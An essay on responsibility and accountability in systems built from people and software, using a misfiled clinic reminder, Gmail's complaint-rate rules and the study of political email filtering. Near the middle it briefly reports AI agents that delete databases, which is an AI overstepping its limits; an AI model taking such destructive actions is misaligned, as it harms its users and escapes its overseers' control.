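# Responsibility in Algorithmic Systems That Depend on People

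## What responsibility and accountability mean in a system of people and software

Many computer systems produce their results jointly with the people who use them. Spam filters depend on users who report junk mail, ride-hailing companies rate drivers using passengers' star ratings, and in some welfare offices software proposes a decision that a caseworker signs. When such a system harms someone, each contributor can blame another, and it is hard to establish who should answer for the harm. Philosophers, lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists have written about this difficulty, mostly using the terms "responsibility" and "accountability", but they disagree about what those terms mean.

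In a simple invented case, a clinic emails a patient that an appointment has moved to Tuesday. The patient wants the message, but the mail service puts it in the spam folder, and the patient misses the appointment.

The clinic contributed, because it sent its reminders from the same address as its monthly newsletter. So did some readers who had tired of the newsletter and clicked "report spam", since the filter learns from those clicks. Engineers chose what the filter measures and how suspicious a message must look before the filter diverts it. The operator, which is the organisation that runs the system and sets its rules (Google, in the case of Gmail), decided to send suspect mail to a folder many people rarely open. The filter put the reminder in that folder, and the patient never looked there.

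The engineers' part is easy to overlook. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Diakopoulos counts an algorithm's criteria, its training data and the meaning of its categories among the human influences on it. Engineers can also tune a classifier to make fewer false positives (here, wanted mail marked as spam) or fewer false negatives (spam let through), but reducing one kind of error increases the other. Diakopoulos treats the balance as a value judgment because it favours some people over others. Whoever set the clinic's filter traded the risk of losing a reminder against the risk of a fraudulent invoice reaching somebody's inbox, whether or not they thought of it that way.

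A sociotechnical system is one whose results come from people, organisations and software working together. The usual example is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a set of teaching materials, treats safety as a property of the whole system in which the machine is used. For instance, an unreported accident cannot help anyone prevent the next one, and the technician cannot see that the patient is in trouble if someone has unplugged the camera in the treatment room.

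How one judges a system can depend on how much of it one examines. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) uses the example of a credit score. One can ask whether the score predicts default, whether it works properly when loan officers and applicants use it, or whether lending as a whole discriminates against some groups. Similarly, a spam filter could score well on a test set of old messages while the whole email service, including its folders and users' clicks, keeps losing a clinic's mail.

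### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), described a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for the ship's safety (role responsibility). He was also responsible for its loss, because his drinking caused it (causal responsibility). The court and other people held him responsible for the loss (liability responsibility), and doctors found him sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity responsibility). For a case like the email, it is convenient to separate legal liability from moral responsibility and to treat capacity as a condition of blame, which leaves four senses: causal, role, legal and moral.

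Everyone on the list is causally responsible for the missed appointment, and so is the filter, because each helped bring it about. Their contributions are unequal. The reminder would probably still have gone to the spam folder if any one reader had not clicked, but it might not have if the threshold had been more lenient. Knowing the facts is also not enough to identify the causes. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models*, drew three causal diagrams of the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In one, the safety driver could steer the car directly, in another only through the software, and in the last not at all. In the last diagram, the driver is not among the people who can answer for the death. Poechhacker and Kacianka do not say which diagram is right, but argue that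 people have to state and defend the one they use.

Blame also affects how people judge cause. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) reports an experiment in which participants named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident more often when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. A patient who already dislikes the mail company will likely conclude that it caused the trouble. This is a good reason to establish what caused the trouble before deciding who is to blame.

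A role gives someone a task or duty before anything goes wrong. The operator's task is to run the filter, its engineers' task is to test it, and the clinic's task is to reach its patients. The newsletter readers have no comparable task, because nobody appointed them to judge mail for other people. Most of them probably thought they were tidying their own inboxes.

Legal liability concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay, which depends on local law and contracts. The clinic might owe the patient compensation for failing to give notice even though it played a small causal role, while the operator may have disclaimed liability in its terms of service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay compensation neglects other important questions, such as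 who owes an explanation.

Moral responsibility is about praise and blame, and on most accounts it requires some knowledge of what one was doing and some control over it. A reader who reported the clinic's newsletter because they honestly took it for junk has done nothing wrong, but a competitor who reported it to damage the clinic has, even though both made the same click. Similarly, an engineer who knew that the filter often lost medical reminders and did nothing about it can be blamed in a way that a colleague who could not have known cannot.

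### Accountability as a relationship

A party can be responsible in all four senses without anyone ever questioning it, but accountability requires someone who can. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens reduces accountability to "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". An actor owes this obligation to a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine to bad publicity. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition. Bovens keeps them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction separates answering to someone from merely informing them.

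The definition is narrow enough to test against the email. If the patient complains through the mail service's help page and the operator may ignore the complaint, the operator is not accountable, even if it sends an automatic reply. Publishing spam statistics would not make it accountable either, because Bovens holds that transparency alone does not put any particular forum in a position to scrutinise anyone. The operator would be accountable to a court or regulator with the power to demand an explanation. The newsletter readers are accountable to nobody, because they can press the button without giving a reason.

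Sometimes the forum also gave the actor its task. The forum is then a principal, and the actor is the agent that does the task on its behalf. Bovens counts both parliament and a court that questions a minister as forums, but only parliament is the minister's principal. The difference matters to people who had no part in giving the actor its task. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites a finding that the World Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A mail company could likewise answer well to its account holders and badly to a clinic that writes to them.

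Maranke Wieringa applied Bovens's scheme to algorithms in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), which reviewed 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018 and arrived at the idea of a "networked account". Different actors are involved in a system's design, development and use, and each may have to answer to different forums inside or outside the organisation. The account may cover all or part of the system. Wieringa names decision makers, developers and users among the actors who must explain themselves. This is reasonable for a caseworker who relies on a risk score, but it fits the newsletter readers badly, since they have no forum to answer to and little idea that they influenced anyone else's mail.

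The emphasis on people and forums is partly meant to correct the focus of public debate about algorithmic accountability. Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, complains that this debate dwells on algorithms and their opacity, when accountability is a social practice with actors, forums and shared norms. Disclosing the filter's code would help the patient only if somebody had to answer for what it revealed.

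### Many hands and three other barriers

A forum with real powers still has to find the right actor. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands", because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Bovens adds that responsibility is also hard to trace over time. Committee members inherit rules that nobody remembers making and leave before their own take effect, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

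Bovens describes four ways in which forums cope:

- A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, and leave the individuals aside.
- It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone and then questions subordinates down the chain.
- It can hold any member to account for the whole. Bovens finds this morally crude except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.
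- It can judge each person by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor.

Judging each person separately is the fairest of these approaches, but it needs the most information, which is hard to get when many people contribute to an outcome. All four also assume an organisation with members. They would apply to the mail company's engineers and chief executive but not to the newsletter readers, who belong to no organisation that a forum could summon.

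The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), along with three other barriers to accountability: "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains these barriers through a theory of blame she had taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In that theory, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. When many people are involved, it is harder to tell who caused the harm. Talk of bugs obscures whether any action was faulty. Scapegoating the computer hides the people who could be at fault, and ownership without liability lets a party that is to blame avoid answering for the harm.

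In Nissenbaum's original account, software involved many hands because no one in a company made all the decisions, separate teams wrote separate modules, programs depended on other programs, and hardware could fail as well as code. Machine learning adds more stages, often handled by different people. One group frames the problem and gathers data, others choose a type of model, train many versions and pick the best by some measure, and others monitor it in use. Any of them may start from a model trained by another company, which was also the work of many people. A choice at any of these stages could cause a clinic's mail to go astray.

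Cooper and colleagues change the argument about bugs more deeply. In 1996, calling an error an unavoidable bug was often an obvious excuse. Statistical classifiers, however, do make mistakes, and engineers usually distrust one that makes none, since it has probably memorised its training examples. So the operator can truthfully tell the patient that every filter misplaces some mail. This explains why errors occur, but it does not justify how many there were or that they affected medical reminders.

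Computers have also become more convincing scapegoats. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting but intends nothing. Talk of intelligent systems makes this mistake easier, and Cooper and colleagues add that the slogan "accountable algorithms" does too. Mathematical guarantees can help people avoid responsibility as well. If engineers promise that a tumour detector will be right 94 per cent of the time, and it is, they can say that the missed tumours are within specification, even though people decided that this error rate was acceptable. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company can switch between excuses. It can answer a complaint about a single error by saying that the overall rate is as promised and, if that fails, call the error a bug.

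The phrase "ownership without liability" described a software industry that strengthened its property rights while its licences disclaimed responsibility for harm. By 2022 companies were also using trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, and some were blaming users, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The patient who "should have checked the spam folder" is blamed in the same way, though the case is more minor. Cooper and colleagues see the same danger for users who help to design a system, because a company can later blame them even when they are the ones harmed.

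### When nobody answers and when nobody qualifies

People say that "nobody is responsible" in two different situations. In one, called diffusion, several people are responsible but no one holds them to account. Kroll's account of the first Ariane 5 launch, in June 1996, is a clear example. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, software crashed when it tried to fit a number into a format too small for it, and the other copy, running the same computation, also failed. The guidance system interpreted the resulting bad data as a real deviation and swung the engines, which sent the rocket off course, and it destroyed itself. The direct loss was about $370 million. The board of inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers. Many of them could have exposed the fault, but each group had attended only to its own part, and no individual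 answered for the loss. Kroll does not think this was necessarily a failure, because the European Space Agency as a whole was responsible and changed how its engineers worked.

The other situation is the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. A harm has occurred, but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. Matthias argued that the maker of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot, in principle, predict everything it will do, so both the maker and the user lack the knowledge and control that blame requires. If the clinic's mail service had tested its filter carefully, its engineers had no warning of trouble, and the newsletter readers all clicked in good faith, then on Matthias's view there may be nobody to blame.

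The main reply is that such gaps are rarer than they look, and that organisations can avoid most of those that remain. Although nobody could have foreseen that this particular reminder would vanish, everyone at the company could foresee that some wanted mail would vanish, and someone chose how much. A system's error rate can be quite predictable even when its individual outputs are not, and the people who set or accepted that rate had both knowledge and control. Kroll points out that an organisation can avoid gaps by naming in advance the leader who will answer for a whole project. Cooper and colleagues trace the barriers to the way companies make and sell software, not to software itself. They also propose strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm compensates the victim whether or not anyone can prove fault.

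The reply seems to me too quick only on the moral side, a defender of Matthias might say, and there is something in that.

Strict liability determines who pays for a harm, but not whether anyone deserves blame. This is less troubling on a position of Nissenbaum's, reported by Lechterman, that someone can be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it, as an owner is for what a pet does. That is probably enough for the misfiled reminder, because the patient mainly needs someone who must explain the loss and put it right. The gap in responsibility is harder to dismiss when software has more freedom to act. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write of an "accountability vacuum" around AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves. Such agents already delete databases and advise patients.

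Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"), use "responsibility gap" more loosely than Matthias, for any case in which an organisation has failed to assign responsibility. They want organisations to assign it before they introduce the software, but insist that the responsibility a person receives must never exceed that person's practical power to decide. A mail company that made its help-desk staff answerable for lost messages without giving them a say over the filter would have assigned responsibility but failed to meet this condition.

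## How users' spam flags become a filter's decisions

The newsletter readers' power over the patient's mail depends on what the mail service does when someone clicks "Report spam". Gmail is a useful example because Google publishes detailed rules for senders, although it keeps the filter's workings secret to stop spammers from learning to evade it. The click is a user signal, meaning a user action that a system learns from. It affects the reader's own account, the filter's training examples, and the sender's complaint record.

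### From a click to a score

According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, a reported message moves to the reader's Spam folder, and later messages from the same sender may go there too. A reader can reverse this by pressing "Not spam". Adding the sender to one's contacts also keeps their mail out of Spam, according to Google's *Block or unblock an email address in Gmail*. If reporting a message had no other effect, a reader who reported the clinic's newsletter because they were tired of it could lose only their own reminders from the clinic.

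Google also receives a copy of the message and may analyse it. The copy and the reader's verdict together form a training label, an example from which software learns to tell spam from other mail. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account, the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote that their rule-learning software relied heavily on users' verdicts. Gmail also counted how much spam and how much other mail came from each internet domain and each IP address (the number that identifies a sending machine), and used the counts to calculate a reputation score. It immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. The counts included the filter's own classifications as well as users' verdicts.

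For both the labels and the counts, the operator adds up many people's clicks and applies the result to everyone, so people who had never heard of the patient could affect the patient's mail.

Gmail combines these signals with technical ones. In a letter to the US Federal Election Commission about political email, Google (2022) listed as signals the characteristics of the IP address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and what users do. Authentication lets the receiving service check that a message comes from the domain it names. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, a sender can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (a standard called SPF) or add a digital signature to each message (DKIM). Large senders must do both and publish a policy for messages that fail the checks (DMARC).

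Some of these signals depend on other senders. If several organisations send from one IP address, as customers of a mailing service often do, each one's conduct affects the reputation they share. A clinic's reputation could therefore fall because of a careless marketer it has never dealt with. The guidelines also recommend separate sending addresses for promotions and account notices. Following this advice might have limited the damage to the clinic's reminders, though the reminders and the newsletter would still have shared the domain's reputation.

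A simple classifier, meaning a program that sorts items into categories, shows how such different signals can produce one decision. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, tested one on a large collection of users' email. Leaving out the small errors that come from compressing the data, their rule is:

score = (w₀ · x) + (wᵤ · x)

mark as spam if score > θ

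Here x is a list of numbers that describe the message, w₀ holds the weights learned from everybody's labels, wᵤ holds the extra weights learned from user u's labels, and θ is the threshold. The dot means the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the pooled weights are −1 for passing authentication, +0.5 for containing a link, and +1 for every tenth of a percentage point in the sender's complaint rate, and the threshold is 2. The clinic's reminder passes authentication and contains a link. If 0.1 per cent of the clinic's messages draw complaints, the reminder scores 0.5 and reaches the inbox. If the rate rises to 0.3 per cent, the same reminder scores 2.5 and goes to spam. It would still reach the inbox of a patient who has the clinic in their contacts, with a personal weight of −2. It would go to spam even at the lower complaint rate for a reader who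 once flagged the newsletter, with a personal weight of +3.

Weinberger and colleagues had 3.2 million emails from 433,167 users, each labelled by a user as spam or not spam. Adding personal weights to the pooled ones cut the spam that got through by up to 30 per cent on average, at the same rate of lost wanted mail. Users who had labelled many messages gained most, but those who had labelled none also saw almost 20 per cent less spam, even though nothing had trained their personal weights. Weinberger and colleagues explain that the personal weights capture individual tastes and leave the pooled weights closer to a common definition of spam, but they did not test this separately. If it is right, giving users their own weights also protects other people's mail from those users' dislikes.

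Somebody still has to choose θ. In this experiment, the researchers set it so that exactly 1 per cent of wanted test mail would go to spam, following a convention in the field that losing wanted mail is much worse than letting spam through. At that rate, a person who receives twenty wanted messages a day would lose one about every five days. Google states in its letter that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure does not measure how much wanted mail is also blocked.

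TSPA, a professional association for people who police online services, describes other ways to set a threshold. An operator might, for example, remove whatever a classifier scores above 0.99 and send anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. A large mail service can hardly send its uncertain cases to reviewers, because it handles billions of messages a day. In practice, recipients do the reviewing, and only if they open their spam folders.

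### Google's complaint-rate limits

One of Google's signals is the share of a sender's mail that users report as spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep this rate below 0.1 per cent and never let it reach 0.3 per cent. The FAQ is mainly for bulk senders, which send close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does so once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

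According to Google, a bulk sender's delivery worsens gradually as its spam rate rises. It already suffers above 0.1 per cent, and suffers more from 0.3 per cent upwards. Above 0.3 per cent, the sender also loses access to "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. *Gmail’s 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target*, an article on the trade site emailexpert, calls 0.3 per cent a "cliff edge", which is a little misleading given the gradual effect that Google describes. It also reports that Gmail's tool for senders now displays a warning above 0.1 per cent. Many senders had treated rates between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent as acceptable.

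Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines the spam rate as the share of messages delivered to the inboxes of "engaged" recipients that those recipients mark as spam. A sender therefore cannot lower its rate by mailing abandoned accounts. Google calculates the rate daily, so a few flags can raise it sharply when a mailing is small. If the clinic's newsletter reached the inboxes of 1,000 engaged recipients and three of them flagged it, that day's rate would be 0.3 per cent. The clinic might never find out, because the dashboards can omit data on low-volume days to protect users' privacy.

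### Two senders with equally unwanted mail

A complaint rate depends on how many people dislike the mail and how readily they report it. For example, a bookshop and a garden centre might each deliver 100,000 messages, of which 2,000 are unwanted. The bookshop's customers flag 5 per cent of the unwanted messages, while the garden centre's customers flag 15 per cent. The operator sends a company's mail to spam if its complaint rate exceeds an illustrative threshold of 0.2 per cent.

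| | Bookshop | Garden centre |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages delivered | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unwanted messages | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of unwanted messages flagged | 5% | 15% |
| Flags | 100 | 300 |
| Complaint rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Result at a 0.2% threshold | Inbox | Spam |

The operator filters only the garden centre, although the two companies' mail is equally unwelcome. If the garden centre sends the same mailing again, 98,000 messages that people want will go to spam along with the 2,000 they don't want. The bookshop can keep sending its 2,000 unwanted messages.

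The complaint rate is the share of mail that is unwanted multiplied by the share of unwanted mail that people flag. For the garden centre, 2 per cent times 15 per cent gives 0.3 per cent. A company with three times the share of unwanted mail, whose customers flagged only 5 per cent of it, would have the same rate. The operator cannot tell from the rate which of the two shares is high. Moving the threshold does not solve this, because any limit would treat the two companies alike. A limit of 0.05 per cent would filter both, and one of 0.4 per cent would filter neither.

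The difference in flagging could have ordinary causes. Taylor and colleagues note that many people rarely or never use the spam button, and mention those who download their mail into another program, where Gmail's button does not appear. If more of the bookshop's customers read their mail that way, the bookshop would get fewer flags and look better as a result. An easy way to unsubscribe also reduces flags, because annoyed readers can use that instead.

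### Why the error persists

Some of the garden centre's customers will notice that its mail is missing and correct the mistake, but they have to look in the spam folder first. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who wanted the 98,000 messages look there, and that one in ten of those presses "Not spam". That makes 196 corrections and leaves 97,804 wanted messages in the spam folder.

The garden centre's complaint rate will then look excellent. Nobody can report a message as spam if it is already in the spam folder, and Google counts a rescued message as if it had gone straight to the inbox. The rate would be calculated on the few rescued messages, none of which would be flagged. On its help page, Google explains that a high rate can suddenly drop to 0 because Gmail is sending so much of the mail to spam, and warns senders that an extremely low rate may be inaccurate.

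A sender's reputation may not recover when the rate does. In the system that Taylor and colleagues described, the filter's own classifications counted towards a sender's reputation, so each message it diverted could make the next one look more suspicious. Mistakes can also persist through the training data. Users click only to correct mistakes, so a correctly sorted message looks the same in the data as a mistake nobody noticed. If engineers assumed that everything left in the spam folder was spam, they would use the clinic's reminder as an example of spam when training the next version of the filter. The Google engineers used rules of thumb to choose training messages and reduce this problem, but they did not say how well these worked.

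In their paper's abstract, the engineers treat the fact that users rarely feel the need to check the spam folder as a sign that the filter seldom diverts wanted mail. Later, they complain that many users hardly ever look there to report errors. This undermines the inference, because people who do not look cannot know what they have missed. The engineers also considered sorting the folder by how suspicious each message was, which would have helped people find mistakes, but saw that spammers could use the order to test their messages.

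A spam filter that learns from users' flags is a case of what Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, call feedback, in which people and an algorithm react to each other and so change the algorithm without further work by engineers. Their main example is a Chicago police list that ranked people partly by their contact with the police. Officers who followed the list met those people more often, and the new contacts went back into the software. The list kept going because it produced more data about the people on it, whereas a spam filter's mistake can last because diverting the mail cuts off most of the data that would expose the mistake.

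A bulk sender whose mail is filtered can still ask Google for mitigation if its complaint rate stays below 0.3 per cent for the required week and it meets the other rules. The rate may stay that low because filtered mail draws no complaints. However, the sender has to know that something is wrong, and Google decides whether to help.

### What people can express with a flag

A filter's operator has to guess what each click meant. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, studied the buttons people use to report social media content, and called flags "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a short-video service, a user could report a post but could not give a reason, say how serious the problem was or withdraw the report. Other sites offered menus, but only of categories the company had chosen. None let a user say that something was disturbing but should stay up.

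A spam flag similarly shows only that one person did not want one message in their inbox. The operator cannot tell from it whether the sender broke any rule, whether the person once signed up for the mail, or whether anyone else would want it. Google acknowledges in its letter that people flag mail because they do not know they subscribed, because there is too much of it, or because they are clearing a cluttered inbox. Taylor and colleagues defined spam as anything the user does not want, and by that definition none of these people has made a mistake about their own mail. Problems start when the operator treats their flags as evidence about other people's mail.

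Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags serve companies in two ways. Users do unpaid work as "a volunteer corps of regulators", and the company can defend a contested decision by saying it followed its community's wishes. In one case they describe, Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing after several users flagged it as graphic sexual content, then later restored it and apologised. Users had complained, but Facebook had written the category and acted on the complaints. Google makes a milder version of the same defence in its FAQ, which says that recipients, "not Google", determine whether a message is promotional. Recipients do make that judgement, but Google decided to let it affect delivery.

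People sometimes flag posts to help others as well as themselves. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 social media users who had recently flagged something, most of them from marginalised groups. Many flagged out of what the researchers call generalised reciprocity, expecting that online spaces would stay clean if everyone did their part. They firmly believed that platforms must offer flags, but had large gaps in their understanding of what happened to a flag after they sent it. They also found it tiring to judge and classify posts, and worried about their privacy.

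The researchers chose people who had given thoughtful answers on a screening form, so these users were probably unusually conscientious. They were also reporting offensive posts, not newsletters. Even so, the interviews show that people can use the same kind of button for very different purposes. Someone who flags a post to protect strangers intends to affect other people, while someone clearing out an inbox may not, but both flags affect others once they are pooled.

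### Coordinated flagging and defences against it

Some people deliberately exploit pooling. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, where fans of celebrities publicly organised mass reports against posts that criticised their idols. TSPA mentions Instagram users who lost their accounts after scammers filed many false reports, hoping to take over the usernames and sell them. A competitor with three addresses on the clinic's newsletter list could flag a mailing of 1,000 three times and bring its spam rate to 0.3 per cent, if the mail service held so small a sender to that rate and counted those accounts as engaged.

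Attackers can also cast false "not spam" votes. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes "vote gaming", in which spammers take over other people's webmail accounts and use programs to click "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes make the spam look legitimate, so the spammers can use the same IP addresses for longer. An operator therefore cannot protect the clinic simply by giving more weight to "not spam" clicks.

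A common defence is to trust some flaggers more than others. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, designed a system that groups nearly identical messages into a campaign and adds up the trust scores of the people who reported it:

campaign score = sum of trust(u) over all trusted users u who reported it

The system marks the campaign as spam if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold were 2, three reporters with trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would be enough. The system ignores reports from users whose trust is below a minimum, so two hundred newly created accounts would have no effect. Users gain trust by reporting the same messages as other trusted users, and the system limits how often they can gain it so that an attacker cannot build trust quickly.

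Zheleva and colleagues tested the filtering on real complaints from a large email provider, but those data contained no known attackers. They simulated attacks, and the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts. Real attackers may behave differently.

Their method also measures reliability by agreement, so a user who honestly wants mail that most trusted users report will look unreliable. More importantly, this weighting would not help the garden centre, because all 300 of its flags came from honest customers reporting mail they did not want. Defences against false flags do not correct errors that arise because some groups flag more readily than others.

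Some companies choose their trusted flaggers by name. Crawford and Gillespie report that in 2014 YouTube announced a list of "super flaggers" who could report up to 20 videos at once, and that a British police unit used this status to report material it considered extremist. The European Union later gave trusted flaggers a legal status in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 22, a national regulator can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. Platforms must deal with its notices first, but they still decide what to do with the content. A trusted flagger must publish a report on its notices at least once a year, and the regulator can withdraw the status.

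Under Article 23 of the Act, if someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent. This should work against a persistent individual. It is less suited to a campaign like the one on Weibo, because if a thousand fans each send one false report, none of them has done so frequently.

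The Act also requires more of an ordinary complainant than a spam button does. Under Article 16, a notice should explain why the content is illegal, say where it is and, in most cases, give the complainant's name and email address. The platform must tell the complainant what it decided. These rules would not have helped the clinic, because the Act's recitals exclude email from the definition of an online platform. The notices also concern illegal content, and it is legal to send a newsletter that readers find boring.

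### Who makes which choices

Each party controls different steps between a flag and a filtering decision:

- The user chooses whether to flag a message, unsubscribe or just delete it, whether to add a sender to their contacts, and whether to look in the spam folder and rescue what does not belong there.
- The sender chooses whom to write to and how often, whether to authenticate its mail, how easy it is to unsubscribe, whether newsletters and reminders share an address, and which mailing service to use.
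- The operator chooses what a flag counts as evidence of, whether it stays in one account or joins the pool, whose flags carry more weight, and where the threshold lies. It also decides what to tell senders about their complaints and which of them to help when the filter is wrong.

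## The dispute over Gmail and political email

American political campaigns raise a lot of money by email, so they care how much of their mail Gmail sends to spam. During the 2020 election, several candidates complained that mail services were filtering out their messages. In 2022, computer scientists at North Carolina State University published figures that seemed to support the complaints from Republicans. Google, the Republican Party and anti-spam specialists have since given conflicting accounts of who was responsible, and neither the regulators nor the courts have settled the question.

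### The North Carolina State study

Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 236 candidates for president, the Senate and the House. From 1 July to 30 November 2020, the accounts received 318,108 messages. The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched, and these show how each filter treated someone who asked for campaign mail and then did nothing with it.

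In the untouched accounts, Gmail marked 67.6 per cent of Republican messages and 8.2 per cent of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook, by contrast, marked 95.8 per cent of Democratic messages and 75.4 per cent of Republican ones, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic messages. The researchers call these differences biases, but "disparity" is a safer word because it doesn't imply a cause.

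Gmail had the largest disparity in percentage points, but whether Gmail or Outlook looks worse by ratio depends on whether one counts the messages sent to spam or those delivered to the inbox. Gmail was about eight times as likely to send a Republican message to spam as a Democratic one, while Outlook was only 1.3 times as likely to send a Democratic message to spam as a Republican one. But Outlook delivered 24.6 per cent of Republican mail and 4.2 per cent of Democratic mail to the inbox, a ratio of nearly six, while Gmail delivered 91.8 per cent of Democratic mail and 32.4 per cent of Republican mail, a ratio of less than three.

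In its letter to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Google objected that 34 accounts were too few to represent 1.5 billion users. This is a weak objection to the main finding, because Gmail treated all 22 untouched accounts much the same, and the age, ethnicity and gender the researchers assigned to each account made no difference. A better objection is that the two parties' mail may have differed in ways unrelated to politics.

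To deal with this, the researchers would ideally have had both parties send identical messages, but they had no control over what campaigns sent. They used propensity score matching instead, a method that finds similar items in two groups. For Gmail, a statistical model first estimated how likely a message was to be Republican, given its features:

propensity score = Pr(Republican | features of the message)

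The researchers then paired each Republican message with a Democratic one that had nearly the same score, dropped messages without a close match, and compared the spam rates of the two matched groups. They did this once using ten features, such as length, readability, capital letters, links and images, and six more times using words typical of different campaign topics.

The gap between the two parties' spam rates in Gmail stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison of paired messages, so differences in wording and layout explain at most part of it. The gap shrank most, by about 17 points, for messages about campaigns and events. Gmail had marked as spam almost every Republican message about South Carolina or its senator Lindsey Graham, and there were few Democratic messages on those subjects to pair with them.

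The matching did not account for the sender's reputation. Iqbal and colleagues left out the address of the sending server because more than 80 per cent of each party's mail came through four large marketing firms, and they thought a filter was unlikely to penalise mail for coming from such firms. But only two of the firms served both parties, and a campaign's own domain also has a reputation.

The Republican National Committee attached the published version of the study to its FEC complaint, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022). In that version, the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how many emails each campaign sent, how long it had been active, or how many users had reported a given message. These omissions are serious because user reports and sending history affect a filter's decisions. Volume may also have mattered, since Gmail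 tended to mark a larger share of a party's mail as spam in weeks when more of it arrived. The correlation was almost the same for both parties (0.45 for Democrats and 0.44 for Republicans).

Faulty authentication cannot explain the gap. The published version reports that no message failed the SPF or DKIM checks and that only 0.23 per cent failed DMARC. Google was therefore mistaken when it told the FEC that the researchers had not examined whether bulk senders authenticated their mail.

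### What users' own actions changed

The researchers used the remaining twelve accounts on each service to test what users can do about the filter. They read every message in four accounts. In another four, they moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days, and in the last four they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. On Gmail, reading messages made almost no difference, but moving them made a large difference.

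Iqbal and colleagues measured the change with a bias index:

bias index = gap between the parties after the action ÷ gap in the untouched accounts

An index of 1 means the action left the gap unchanged, and 0 means it removed the gap. The table applies the formula to the study's average rates for Gmail.

| Gmail accounts | Republican mail marked as spam | Democratic mail marked as spam | Gap in points | Bias index |
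|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untouched | 67.6% | 8.2% | 59.4 | 1 |
| Spam moved to inbox | 5.34% | 0% | 5.34 | 0.09 |
| Inbox moved to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 | 0.50 |

Moving spam to the inbox nearly closed the gap between the parties, and Gmail then let through almost all mail from both. Moving inbox mail to spam halved the gap, which the researchers describe as an increase in fairness. This is an odd kind of fairness, because Gmail let through no more Republican mail than before and sent much more Democratic mail to spam.

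Gmail was already diverting most Republican mail to spam, so there was less left to divert. The smaller rise for Republicans therefore does not mean that Gmail responded less to the user's wishes about their mail. By these averages, moving messages to spam reduced the mail reaching the inbox by about half for each party, or 16.3 points out of 32.4 for the Republicans and 46 out of 91.8 for the Democrats. These figures are rough because the averages for the untouched accounts cover all five months, while the researchers began moving messages only in mid-September, when Republican spam rates were rising.

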